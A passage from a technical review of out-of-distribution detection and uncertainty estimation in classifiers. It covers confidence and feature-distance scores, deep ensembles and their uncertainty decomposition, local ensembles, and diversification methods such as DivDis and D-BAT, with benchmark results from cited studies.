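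To estimate how well any feature-based detector could do, the same group trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given the features of familiar and new images, each labelled as one or the other. Even with these labels, which a real detector never has, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. For the largest model, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, but it bounds only linear detectors. A more flexible oracle might separate some of the remaining images.

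Actual detectors perform well below the oracle, largely because they give weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues used the new images to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. The directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on the textures and on the plants and animals, so developers can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what the new inputs will look like.

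Summing the MSP and Mahalanobis scores improved detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on the other two sets. The classifier computes its logits from the features, so an input with ordinary features also gets ordinary logits. Epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct, could also serve as a score, but estimating it usually takes more than one model.

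### Training on examples of novelty

A developer can also show the classifier some unfamiliar inputs during training. Outlier exposure adds a term to the training loss:

L = average loss(f(x), y) + α · average loss(f(x′), u).

The first average is over labelled examples and the second is over outliers x′. The target u gives every class the same probability, so the classifier learns to spread its predictions evenly across classes for outliers. The coefficient α sets the weight of the second average.

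Li and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most sets of images from new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the natural photographs that served as outliers. Classification accuracy also fell on ordinary test images, and on covariate-shifted images of the familiar classes it was over 10% lower than with standard training.

A classifier trained to give low confidence on a wide range of images will also give low confidence on some that it could have labelled correctly, such as a blurred photo of a cat. A developer who expects mostly covariate shift could therefore get fewer correct labels than before this training.

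Alternatively, the developer can add a class called "other" and use the outliers as its examples. A cat-dog classifier then has a correct label for an airplane. But the classifier has to learn this class from examples, as it does the rest. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It correctly labelled bottles and cans "other", since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

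The approach suits settings where the developer can list the likely outliers, for example a factory camera that sometimes photographs an empty conveyor belt. Li and colleagues consider it unrealistic for self-driving cars, because the unexpected inputs are different each time.

### Where the scores work

The scores detect some kinds of novelty much better than others. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on five kinds of shift away from ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for a vision transformer, a type of image network, on four of these shifts.

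| Score | New classes | Corrupted images | Computer-generated images | Two trained classes in one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.26 |

All four scores did well on new classes, the kind of novelty researchers designed most of them to detect. No score was best at everything. Averaging Mahalanobis distance over all layers gave the best result on corrupted images and the worst on images with two trained classes, which it ranked as more familiar than ordinary photographs. Using a ResNet-50 instead lowered the AUROC on new classes to 0.67 for MSP and 0.74 for energy. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to several scores at once. For the transformer, this raised the average over all five shifts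 to 0.84, from 0.78 for the best single score.

How the developer trained the network also affects which detector works. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard training recipe's 76.2%, then declined slightly for recipes with higher accuracy. Some of those recipes blend training images, which makes the largest logits of familiar and new inputs more alike. The kind of new input accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector for another 21%.

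In the same experiments, GRAM, a detector that uses feature statistics from many layers, was better than MSP at finding new classes but no better than guessing at finding mistakes on familiar ones. MSP separated correctly labelled familiar images from images of new classes with an AUROC of 0.91, but its score fell to 0.68 when the familiar images were mislabelled. GRAM scored 0.90 in both cases. For telling right labels from wrong ones on familiar images, GRAM had an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.85 for MSP.

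Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 scores on networks trained on small photographs to see which work best in which conditions. Scores based on softmax probabilities were best at detecting errors on familiar images. On a convolutional network, energy and the largest logit were among the best scores for detecting new images close to the training classes, while scores that use the geometry of the features did better as the new images became more distant. On a fine-tuned vision transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a compressed summary of the training features reproduces a new input's features.

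They traced part of this pattern to how tightly the features of each class cluster around their average. From eight measurements of this clustering, they predicted a shortlist of suitable detectors for a network without using any new inputs. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional architecture and tested it on another. The gap between the best detector on each shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the best fixed choice. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a shortlist held about eight detectors and the user would still have to pick one. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists of the same size did about as well as the predicted ones.

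### A contaminated benchmark

Low detection scores sometimes come from the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) tested a detector that switches off parts of a network and records how the features change. Its AUROC was 0.326 on scanned documents, with memos as the supposedly new class. This is far worse than guessing because the detector usually rated memos as more familiar than the other test documents.

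The memos were in fact familiar, because the network had trained on memos and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the network and repeated the test. The detector's AUROC rose to 0.911, and the AUROC for plain Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

Balachandran then developed a test for this kind of leak. If a classifier given the correct labels can separate the "new" class almost perfectly from the features, while every ordinary detector does badly, the class was probably in the training data. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases. Among 24 standard pairs of familiar and new image sets, it flagged only one, which is hard for other reasons. Such leaks therefore do not explain the weak results on standard benchmarks.

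However, test sets can be contaminated in other ways. Balachandran cites a 2023 finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that more than half the images in some widely used sets of "new" images show objects from trained classes. A detector that accepts such an image as familiar is marked wrong, even though it may be right.

The corrected experiments also support Li and colleagues. In 19 clean settings, a linear classifier with access to the labels detected the new class from the network's responses with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without the labels matched it. The responses contained the information needed to detect the new class, but the detectors could not isolate the relevant part without labels.

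### Confident failures that raise no alarm

Checks on a classifier's confidence miss some unfamiliar inputs. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) used images altered until people could no longer recognise them, although the classifier still gave the original label with high confidence. At the alteration strengths tested, MSP and energy flagged none of these images, while Mahalanobis distance flagged all of them at a threshold that flagged 5% of normal images. Only five people took part in the paper's test of whether the images were recognisable, but the difference between the detectors does not depend on that test.

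Shin and Kim (2026) explain in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* why confidence misses so many unfamiliar inputs. MSP is a single number computed from the features, so a small change in the features affects it only if part of the change lies along one particular direction. In a vision transformer with 768 features, small changes in the other 767 independent directions have almost no effect on MSP. The second feature of the toy classifier above is one such direction.

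Distance alone is not the answer if the aim is to catch wrong labels. Over 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance told a transformer's right labels from its wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for MSP. Many inputs are far from the training examples and still get the right label. Shin and Kim's method, CANARY, therefore keeps MSP and adds only what it leaves out:

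1. Remove from the features the 512 directions in which correctly labelled training examples vary most, since MSP already reflects most of what these say about the class.
2. Measure how far the remainder is from those of training examples of the predicted class, using the 100th nearest one.
3. Convert this distance and MSP to percentiles on familiar validation data, and combine them with a weight chosen on the same data.

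CANARY ranked errors at least as well as MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, by the paper's main measure. The improvement was usually small. Average AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855 on the transformer and from 0.832 to 0.841 on the network where MSP was weakest. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method cannot detect a shifted input whose features are typical of the wrong class. For example, it would miss a cow in a desert if the image's features matched those of an ordinary camel photograph.

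Feature distances also work less well on some unfamiliar inputs than on others. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* reports tests of 40 detectors on medical and industrial images with unfamiliar marks. In photographs of skin lesions, Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink than for black ink, even though red ink looks more like the lesions. Most detectors showed a similar gap. The researchers also digitally recoloured charts in the photographs to check that colour itself was the cause.

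Their explanation is that colour varies a lot among the training images, and Mahalanobis distance discounts deviations in directions of high variance. Removing the colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they gradually replaced the covariance matrix Σ with the identity matrix, which stops the discounting.

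An object detector, which draws boxes around the things it finds in an image, can fail with even less warning. If it misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and so no confidence score to check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects the image when the two diverge. On everyday photographs, this raised the share of people found in the accepted images from 64.3% to 84.5%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The method also outperformed standard novelty detectors by a wide margin on six other visual styles. Its advantage comes from the second model, which was trained differently and can represent a person the detector missed.

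## Ensembles of similarly trained classifiers

Training several classifiers and comparing their outputs is a common way to look for doubtful labels. The members of a deep ensemble are networks with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. An ensemble typically has five or ten members, so it takes about five or ten times as much compute to train and run as a single member. Training on the same labelled data is meant to make the members agree on familiar inputs while leaving them free to differ on new ones.

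The user normally averages the members' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest average. If three copies of a cow-camel classifier give "cow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.633. Some ensembles instead average the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiate the averages and rescale the results to sum to 1, which gives 0.675 here.

### Splitting the uncertainty

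The simplest measure of disagreement is how often members choose different labels. A finer measure uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. For M members with predictions p₁, …, p_M,

H(average of the p_m) = average of the H(p_m) + I.

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The mean member entropy is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the ambiguity in the input that more training data would not remove. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It is zero when all members make the same prediction. Researchers use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct.

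| "Cow" probabilities | Total entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.633, 0.633, 0.633 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is the same in the top two rows, and only the mutual information shows that the members in the top row disagree. The bottom row could be a cow in the desert, shown to three members that all learned the background rule. All three are 99% sure that it is a camel, so every measure in the table is low and the ensemble gives no warning.

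Three networks could all predict 0.633 because a photograph is blurred, or because they all failed to learn the same useful feature. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) points out that mean member entropy includes any epistemic uncertainty that the members share. Calling that part "aleatoric" is therefore misleading.

The two terms also constrain each other in small ensembles. Suppose four of five members are certain of "cow" and the fifth gives "camel" a probability of 10%. All the doubt comes from the one member that disagrees, yet the mean member entropy is 0.094 bits and the mutual information only 0.048. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) prove a result in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* which implies that five members predicting over two classes cannot have more mutual information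 at the same total entropy. When members are very confident, the mean member entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, must be larger than the mutual information.

Christensen and colleagues also trained image networks on two small data sets, leaving out three classes to use as new inputs. As the networks grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters, they detected the new classes better, but mutual information fell to about 20% of total entropy. Mean member entropy was often a better detector than mutual information. Adding members improved detection with both scores. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which the two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, so in practice they mostly pick out the same images.

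### Why members make the same mistakes

Ensemble members trained in the same way share training examples, an architecture and a bias towards simple features. Changing the random seed changes a network's initial weights but not which features are easiest to learn. If every network trained on the digit-and-vehicle images ignores the vehicles, an ensemble of them will too.

Classifiers trained with different random seeds disagree on some inputs, but not enough to reveal all their errors. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds. On ObjectNet, pairs of copies agreed on 49% of the images, but each copy was right on only about 26%, so pairs must have given the same wrong label to at least about 23%.

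Larger networks tend to disagree less. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) suggests that a wide network already averages over many internal units, much as an ensemble averages over its members. Averages over many random members are close together, so the outputs of wide networks would be too. Kirsch first showed the effect with explicit averages, by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treating each group's average as one member. As the groups grew, mutual information on photographs of house numbers collapsed, and detection of these photographs as out-of-distribution gradually got worse.

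Kirsch found a similar loss of disagreement in single networks of increasing width, trained on handwritten digits. But the wider networks were slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. Disagreement can shrink on all inputs and still be higher on new inputs than on familiar ones, although any fixed threshold would need resetting.

A shared training history also reduces disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models together for part of the run, then continued each copy with the remaining data in a different order. They measured disagreement by how much averaging the log probabilities reduced the loss. The share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent runs, was roughly

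0.857 · (b / T)^0.445,

where b is the amount of shared training and T is the total. Copies that separate halfway lose about 63%. By extrapolation, copies that separate with 10% of training left lose about 82%. Pairs that trained only small add-on matrices after a late split, a cheap method called LoRA, disagreed two to four times less again.

These experiments continued training on the original task rather than fine-tuning for a new one, but they suggest that classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model will share many errors. The same concern applies to ensembles of reward models, which score answers.

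### Comparison with one larger model

Around 2020, many researchers credited the reliability of deep ensembles under distribution shift to the diversity of their members. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with ensembles of five. Members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones. But each member was also less certain on the shifted images, so the researchers compared shifted and familiar images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. Disagreement was then nearly the same on both, and the differences were either at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

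If that match were exact, the members' disagreement would give no information about whether an image was new beyond what their average uncertainty gave. But all the shifted test sets contained the trained classes, so the experiment does not show whether disagreement helps to detect new classes.

Abe and colleagues then found that disagreement on an input, measured as the variance of the members' probabilities summed over classes, equals the benefit of averaging their predictions, which is the gap between the members' average Brier score and the ensemble's. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. If three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ensemble's score is 0.284 lower than their average, whichever label is right.

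A single larger network brought much the same benefit as an ensemble. Abe and colleagues averaged the predictions of four ResNet-18s and compared them with those of one network about four times as wide. The two had nearly identical Brier scores, and their improvements over a single ResNet-18 on each image had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set. Ensembles were also as accurate on shifted images as one would predict for a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images, even when they mixed architectures.

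*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this result for random feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer learns. When each member has more features than there are training examples and no regularisation, the average prediction of infinitely many members equals that of a single infinitely wide model at every input. The variance among members is the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and the wide model's. It therefore measures how much extra width would change a prediction, but does not measure errors that the wide model would also make.

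More recent results for language models are more favourable to ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split reducible loss, the part of a model's prediction loss above the unavoidable minimum, into the part that averaging removes and the part that remains, which includes errors shared by all members. Across several model families, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in model size cuts the removable part by about 17% to 37% and the remaining part by 32% to 53%. Disagreement between members therefore shrinks with size but accounts for a growing share of the reducible loss, though the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of the minimum loss.

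In the same study, most ensembles did worse than a single model with the same total number of parameters, though the gap generally narrowed with size. Some ensembles overtook the single model on specialised text such as chess games, chemical notation and mathematical proofs, where disagreement could be several times higher than on ordinary text. At the larger sizes, disagreement ranked passages by estimated reducible loss better than a single model's entropy did. Abe and colleagues' finding that a larger network can replace an ensemble may therefore not hold for large language models, especially on unusual inputs.

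### Forcing members to differ

One possible remedy, rewarding members for disagreeing during training, helped ensembles of very small networks but harmed ensembles of ResNet-18s and other large networks. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) found this in a study of nearly 600 ensembles, using several such rewards added to the training loss. It also found that discouraging disagreement did not harm ensembles of large networks and sometimes helped them.

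Large networks classify most training images correctly and with high confidence. If two ensemble members both give the correct label a probability of 99%, their predictions can't differ much unless one of them becomes less accurate. Small networks make more mistakes, so they have more opportunities to make different ones.

The same group also formed over 1,000 ensembles from 304 independently trained networks. Combining different architectures gave slightly better results than combining copies of one, without making the individual members worse. Using stronger members helped far more, even though they disagreed less. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues reached a similar result with language models in 2026. Their diversity penalty increased disagreement at every size, but it also raised the members' losses, which offset almost all of the gain from averaging.

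These failures arise when classifiers are rewarded for disagreeing on training inputs, whose correct labels are known. Classifiers can disagree about an image of a cow in a desert without losing accuracy on the training distribution.

### More data can mean less warning

Li and colleagues extend their criticism of single-classifier detectors to epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a classifier is trained on unlimited labelled pictures of cats and dogs. The data then determine the best parameters, so epistemic uncertainty is zero for every input, including a picture of an airplane, even though airplanes are still outside the training distribution.

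They illustrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, which was a linear layer on top of features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They represented the layer's plausible weights by a normal distribution around the best ones. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and performance fell towards that of a single classifier with the best weights.

Epistemic uncertainty usually falls with more data, but more slowly than the argument might suggest. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured it in image networks trained on growing subsets of standard data sets. It usually fell as a power of the number of examples, on both corrupted and familiar images, and was not negligible even with the full data sets. It rose with one training method that favours flat regions of the loss.

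The argument also assumes that enough data will rule out all but one hypothesis. But any number of photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand would fit both a rule that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background. A method that gave weight to both rules would still show disagreement about a cow in the desert, whereas an ensemble whose members all learned the simpler rule would not. Even the first method would detect only inputs whose labels the training data leaves undetermined, not every novel input. It would miss a cow on an alpine meadow, for example, because both rules label it "cow".

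### What averaging still delivers

Averaging is still a reliable way to improve a classifier. The 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard and reports that they beat approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and OOD detection in several independent benchmarks. It adds that their advantage shrinks once each member is properly calibrated. Abe and colleagues also recommended ensembles in 2022 as a simple way to improve performance, because it is not always easy to train a single larger network that performs as well.

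The benefit of ensembling depends on the type of network. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studies networks that process graphs, such as molecules or road maps, by passing information between neighbouring nodes. Ensembles assign about 20% more probability to the correct labels than single networks do on classic image benchmarks, but the gain was below 1% in graph classification because independently trained members made nearly identical predictions. Ten members did no better than five, and the gains were as small or smaller under covariate shift. In a traffic speed prediction test, the ensemble's probability estimates were worse than those of a baseline that gave the same prediction for every road.

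### Local ensembles around one trained model

Training many networks may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find predictions that the data leave open. Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, look for small changes to one trained network's weights that barely affect its training loss. If such changes would alter the prediction for an input, the training data do not determine that prediction. The method works as follows:

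1. Find the m directions in weight space along which the training loss curves most steeply. All directions perpendicular to these count as flat.
2. For a new input x, compute g(x), the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights.
3. Remove the parts of g(x) that lie along the m steep directions. The length of what remains is the score.

To a first approximation, the score is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction under random weight changes in the flat directions.

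A cow-camel model might have the output θ₁a + θ₂b, where positive means "cow". The animal cue a is 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background cue b is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. In training, a always equals b, so the loss depends only on θ₁ + θ₂. Raising θ₁ and lowering θ₂ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so (1, −1)/√2 is the flat direction. The score is the size of the component along this direction of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters, which is (a, b). A cow on grass has the gradient (1, 1) and a score of 0, while a cow in the desert has the gradient (1, −1) and a score of √2. The score does not depend on θ₁ or θ₂, so it flags the desert cow even if the model relies entirely on the background, whereas an ensemble whose members all relied on the background would miss it.

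Madras and colleagues compared their scores with the disagreement among 20 separately trained networks on four small tabular data sets and found correlations from 0.50 to 0.87. They also fitted networks to a noisy sine curve, with training inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. For one of these networks, the score separated inputs outside those ranges from inputs inside them with an AUROC above 0.9, using only two steep directions.

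A local ensemble covers only hypotheses close to the trained weights, and Madras and colleagues note that more distant ones may fit equally well. In the linear example, the animal cue is already an input to the model, but a deep network that never learned to represent the animal may have no nearby weight setting that follows the animal rule. The results on shared training history also suggest that variations around one trained network disagree less than independently trained networks do. Memory also limits the method, because each of the m directions has as many entries as the network has weights.

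## Training classifiers to disagree on new inputs

Diversification trains several hypotheses that fit the labelled data and rewards them for disagreeing on unlabelled new inputs. If the task is to tell cows from camels, the hypotheses must all label cows on grass correctly, but training rewards them for labelling a cow in the desert differently from one another. The developer then picks one hypothesis, for example by labelling a few of the new inputs.

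### One network with several heads

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, after *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It trains one network with several heads, usually two. A head is a small final layer that turns the network's features into label probabilities, and the heads share everything before it. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run a batch of labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new inputs through the network.
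2. For each head, compute the cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) on the labelled examples.
3. For each pair of heads, compute the mutual information between their labels on the new inputs.
4. For each head, compare how often it gives each label on the new inputs with the frequencies the developer expects.
5. Add up these terms and adjust the weights to lower the total.

The full objective is

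Σ_i CE(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p₀),

where CE is the cross-entropy and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the other two terms. The mutual information is

I(f_i, f_j) = Σ_{a,b} p_ij(a, b) ln [ p_ij(a, b) / (p_i(a) p_j(b)) ].

Here p_ij(a, b) is the probability that head i gives label a while head j gives label b, averaged over the new inputs in the batch, and p_i(a) is the frequency with which head i gives label a. The mutual information is zero if knowing one head's label for an input doesn't help predict the other head's label. The mutual information used to score ensembles is a different quantity, computed from the members' predictions for a single input.

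The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p/q), which grows as the head's label frequencies p_i move away from the expected frequencies p₀. Developers can usually take p₀ from the training labels. Without this term, a head could label every new input "cow". A constant label carries no information about another head's labels, so the mutual information would be zero even though the head had learned no new rule.

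Processing a second batch roughly doubles the computation in a training step. In a test with points on a plane, both heads first learned nearly the same rule and learned different rules only after they fitted the labelled data.

### One model after another

A method called D-BAT appeared at about the same time. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models in sequence, because training them together proved unstable. The first model h₁ learns in the ordinary way. The second, h₂, minimises its classification loss on the labelled data plus α times an agreement loss on the unlabelled inputs. For two classes, the agreement loss on one input is

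A = −ln [ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for labels 0 and 1. The bracket is the probability of getting different labels if we draw one at random from each model's prediction. With more classes, D-BAT takes one model's predicted class as the first label and lumps all the others together as the second.

D-BAT searches for a second classifier that disagrees with the first on new inputs, much as Rejectron does. Rejectron withholds labels where the two classifiers disagree, while D-BAT keeps the second classifier as a candidate for labelling those inputs.

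Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the second model finds the other feature in a simple case. Suppose the first model goes by the background, and the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass, in equal numbers. The first model calls the cows "camel" and the camels "cow", so the second model must label both correctly to disagree with it. The second model learns the other two combinations, cows on grass and camels on sand, from the training data, so it goes by the animal.

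### Independent labels or opposite labels

The two losses favour different rules for the second head, and the difference is easiest to see on balanced data. Suppose the unlabelled set has 25 photographs each of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The first head classifies by background. The table shows three rules that the second head could follow. The mutual information values are for heads that are certain of every label. D-BAT's loss would be infinite wherever such heads agreed, so its values are for heads with 99% confidence.

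| Rule of the second head | Share of labels that match the first head's | Mutual information | D-BAT's agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 3.92 |
| Animal | 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| Opposite of the background rule | 0% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.02 |

Mutual information is as high when the heads always differ as when they always agree, because either way the first head's label determines the second's. DivDis therefore favours the animal rule here. D-BAT's disagreement loss is lowest for the opposite rule, which labels a cow on grass "camel" and gets every training example wrong. Only the classification loss on the labelled data keeps the second model from learning that rule.

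If the unlabelled photographs show only cows on sand and camels on grass, the result is reversed. The animal rule now differs from the background rule on every photograph, which is ideal for D-BAT, but the two rules' mutual information is ln 2, the maximum.

Each group used one of these cases to argue against the other's kind of loss. Lee and colleagues point out that a head that always outputs the opposite of another still relies on the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information, which they call "theoretically the wrong measure", assigns zero diversity to two models that disagree on every new input. Each objection is correct for the data its group had in mind.

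D-BAT works with small batches because its loss is a sum over single inputs. This is a practical advantage over methods that use mutual information, which depends on label frequencies and so takes a large batch to estimate.

### The first results

Lee and colleagues ran the main tests of DivDis in 2022, using several standard benchmarks from which they removed every training example that contradicted the spurious feature. In their version of Waterbirds, the training set had waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land. The unlabelled images came from the original validation set, which has both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The researchers used 16 labelled images to choose between two heads.

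DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two classifiers. Using labelled images to pick the better classifier in the ensemble raised the ensemble's accuracy only to 36.0%, so DivDis's gain came from its training, not from the extra labels. Without the term on label frequencies, DivDis reached 77.5%.

The next table gives worst-group accuracy on four of these altered benchmarks. JTT trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong, and Group DRO minimises the loss on the group where it is highest.

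| Label, and the spurious feature | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird, background | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open, lipstick | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Rated attractive, smiling | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| How one sentence bears on another, negation words | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

These margins overstate DivDis's advantage. JTT and Group DRO need some training examples that contradict the spurious feature, and the altered benchmarks have none. Neither method uses the unlabelled images. The comparison mostly shows that access to new inputs, even without labels, can make a problem solvable when the training data alone are not enough.

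On the digit-and-vehicle images, where ordinary networks ignore the vehicles, DivDis also trained one head to use them. It did this with unlabelled images that paired digits and vehicles at random. The head reached over 75% accuracy, while JTT, Group DRO and ordinary training did no better than guessing.

DivDis had a weaker result on the ordinary version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the training data do include some counterexamples to the spurious feature. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, while JTT reached 81.1% when tuned with group labels (labels for which spurious feature each example has). When tuned on average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. DivDis therefore depends less on group labels, but a developer who has them could do much better on this task with JTT.

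DivDis was also tested on chest X-rays, where a spurious feature occurs naturally. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain. DivDis raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain, while for patients with one it fell from 0.904 to 0.902. The improvement for patients without a drain was small, even though the unlabelled set had equal numbers of images with and without drains.

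D-BAT had similar success on artificial data. In one set of digits, each digit had its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. Accuracy was 12.3% with ordinary training and 90.2% for the better of D-BAT's two models. On images that joined a digit to a piece of clothing, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 94.8%.

The unlabelled inputs can come from a different population than the one the classifier will label. When Pagliardini and colleagues joined the digits to other kinds of clothing in the unlabelled set, accuracy on the original kinds was still 89.0%. On the digit-and-vehicle images, however, replacing the vehicles in the unlabelled set with frogs, cats and other objects cut accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%.

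Training models to disagree can also help flag unfamiliar inputs. The same group used D-BAT to train four models on five classes of CIFAR-10 and have them disagree on images from the other five. On CIFAR-100 images, this ensemble usually gave its chosen label a probability below 0.7, while an ordinary ensemble often gave probabilities above 0.9. Accuracy on the five training classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for the ordinary ensemble.

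### Which unlabelled data each loss needs

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains when each method works. Its analysis is based on the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the spurious rule gives the correct label. The ratio is 0.5 for the balanced set of 100 photographs above. It is 0 for a set of only cows on sand and camels on grass, and 1 for a set that resembles the training data.

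They proved their main result for points in a square, with straight lines through the centre as the possible boundaries. A point is truly positive if it lies in the right half. The training points come only from the top left, where they are negative, and the bottom right, where they are positive. A rule that calls the bottom half positive therefore fits them perfectly, and the proof assumes that the first model learns this spurious rule. The two rules disagree in the top right and bottom left. The second model then learns the following:

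| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled points | Second model under D-BAT | Second model under DivDis's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The correct rule | A diagonal boundary |
| 0.5 | The opposite of the spurious rule | The correct rule |

At a ratio of 0, the diagonal boundary agrees with the spurious rule on exactly half of the unlabelled points, which makes the two independent. But the spurious rule is wrong on all of those points, so the diagonal rule is right on only half of them, no better than a guess. As the ratio rises, the boundary turns towards the correct one. Its angle to the horizontal axis is

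β(r) = 90° − arctan[(1 − 2r) / (1 − r)],

which gives 45° at r = 0, about 56° at r = 0.25 and 90° at r = 0.5.

The proof applies to a version of DivDis that trains its heads one after the other, using models that are certain of every label. Benoit and colleagues also ran the original DivDis on the same problem, and it also found the correct rule only when the data were balanced.

The pattern also appeared with neural networks. On digit-and-vehicle images, D-BAT was most accurate at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. Neither tuning the weight on disagreement nor adding hypotheses made up for the lost accuracy.

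The choice between balanced and opposed data mattered much less with photographs of faces, where gender was spuriously correlated with hair colour. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a ratio of 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, while the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. At a ratio of 1, D-BAT fell to 74.6% and sequential DivDis to 73.2%.

D-BAT can evidently do well away from its best ratio, since it reached 94.8% accuracy on randomly paired digits and clothing, a ratio of 0.5. Its success with coloured digits was easier to predict, because with ten colours assigned at random, the colour rule is right on only about a tenth of the images, which is close to D-BAT's ideal ratio. The mixed backgrounds in the Waterbirds test also gave DivDis the ratio at which it works best.

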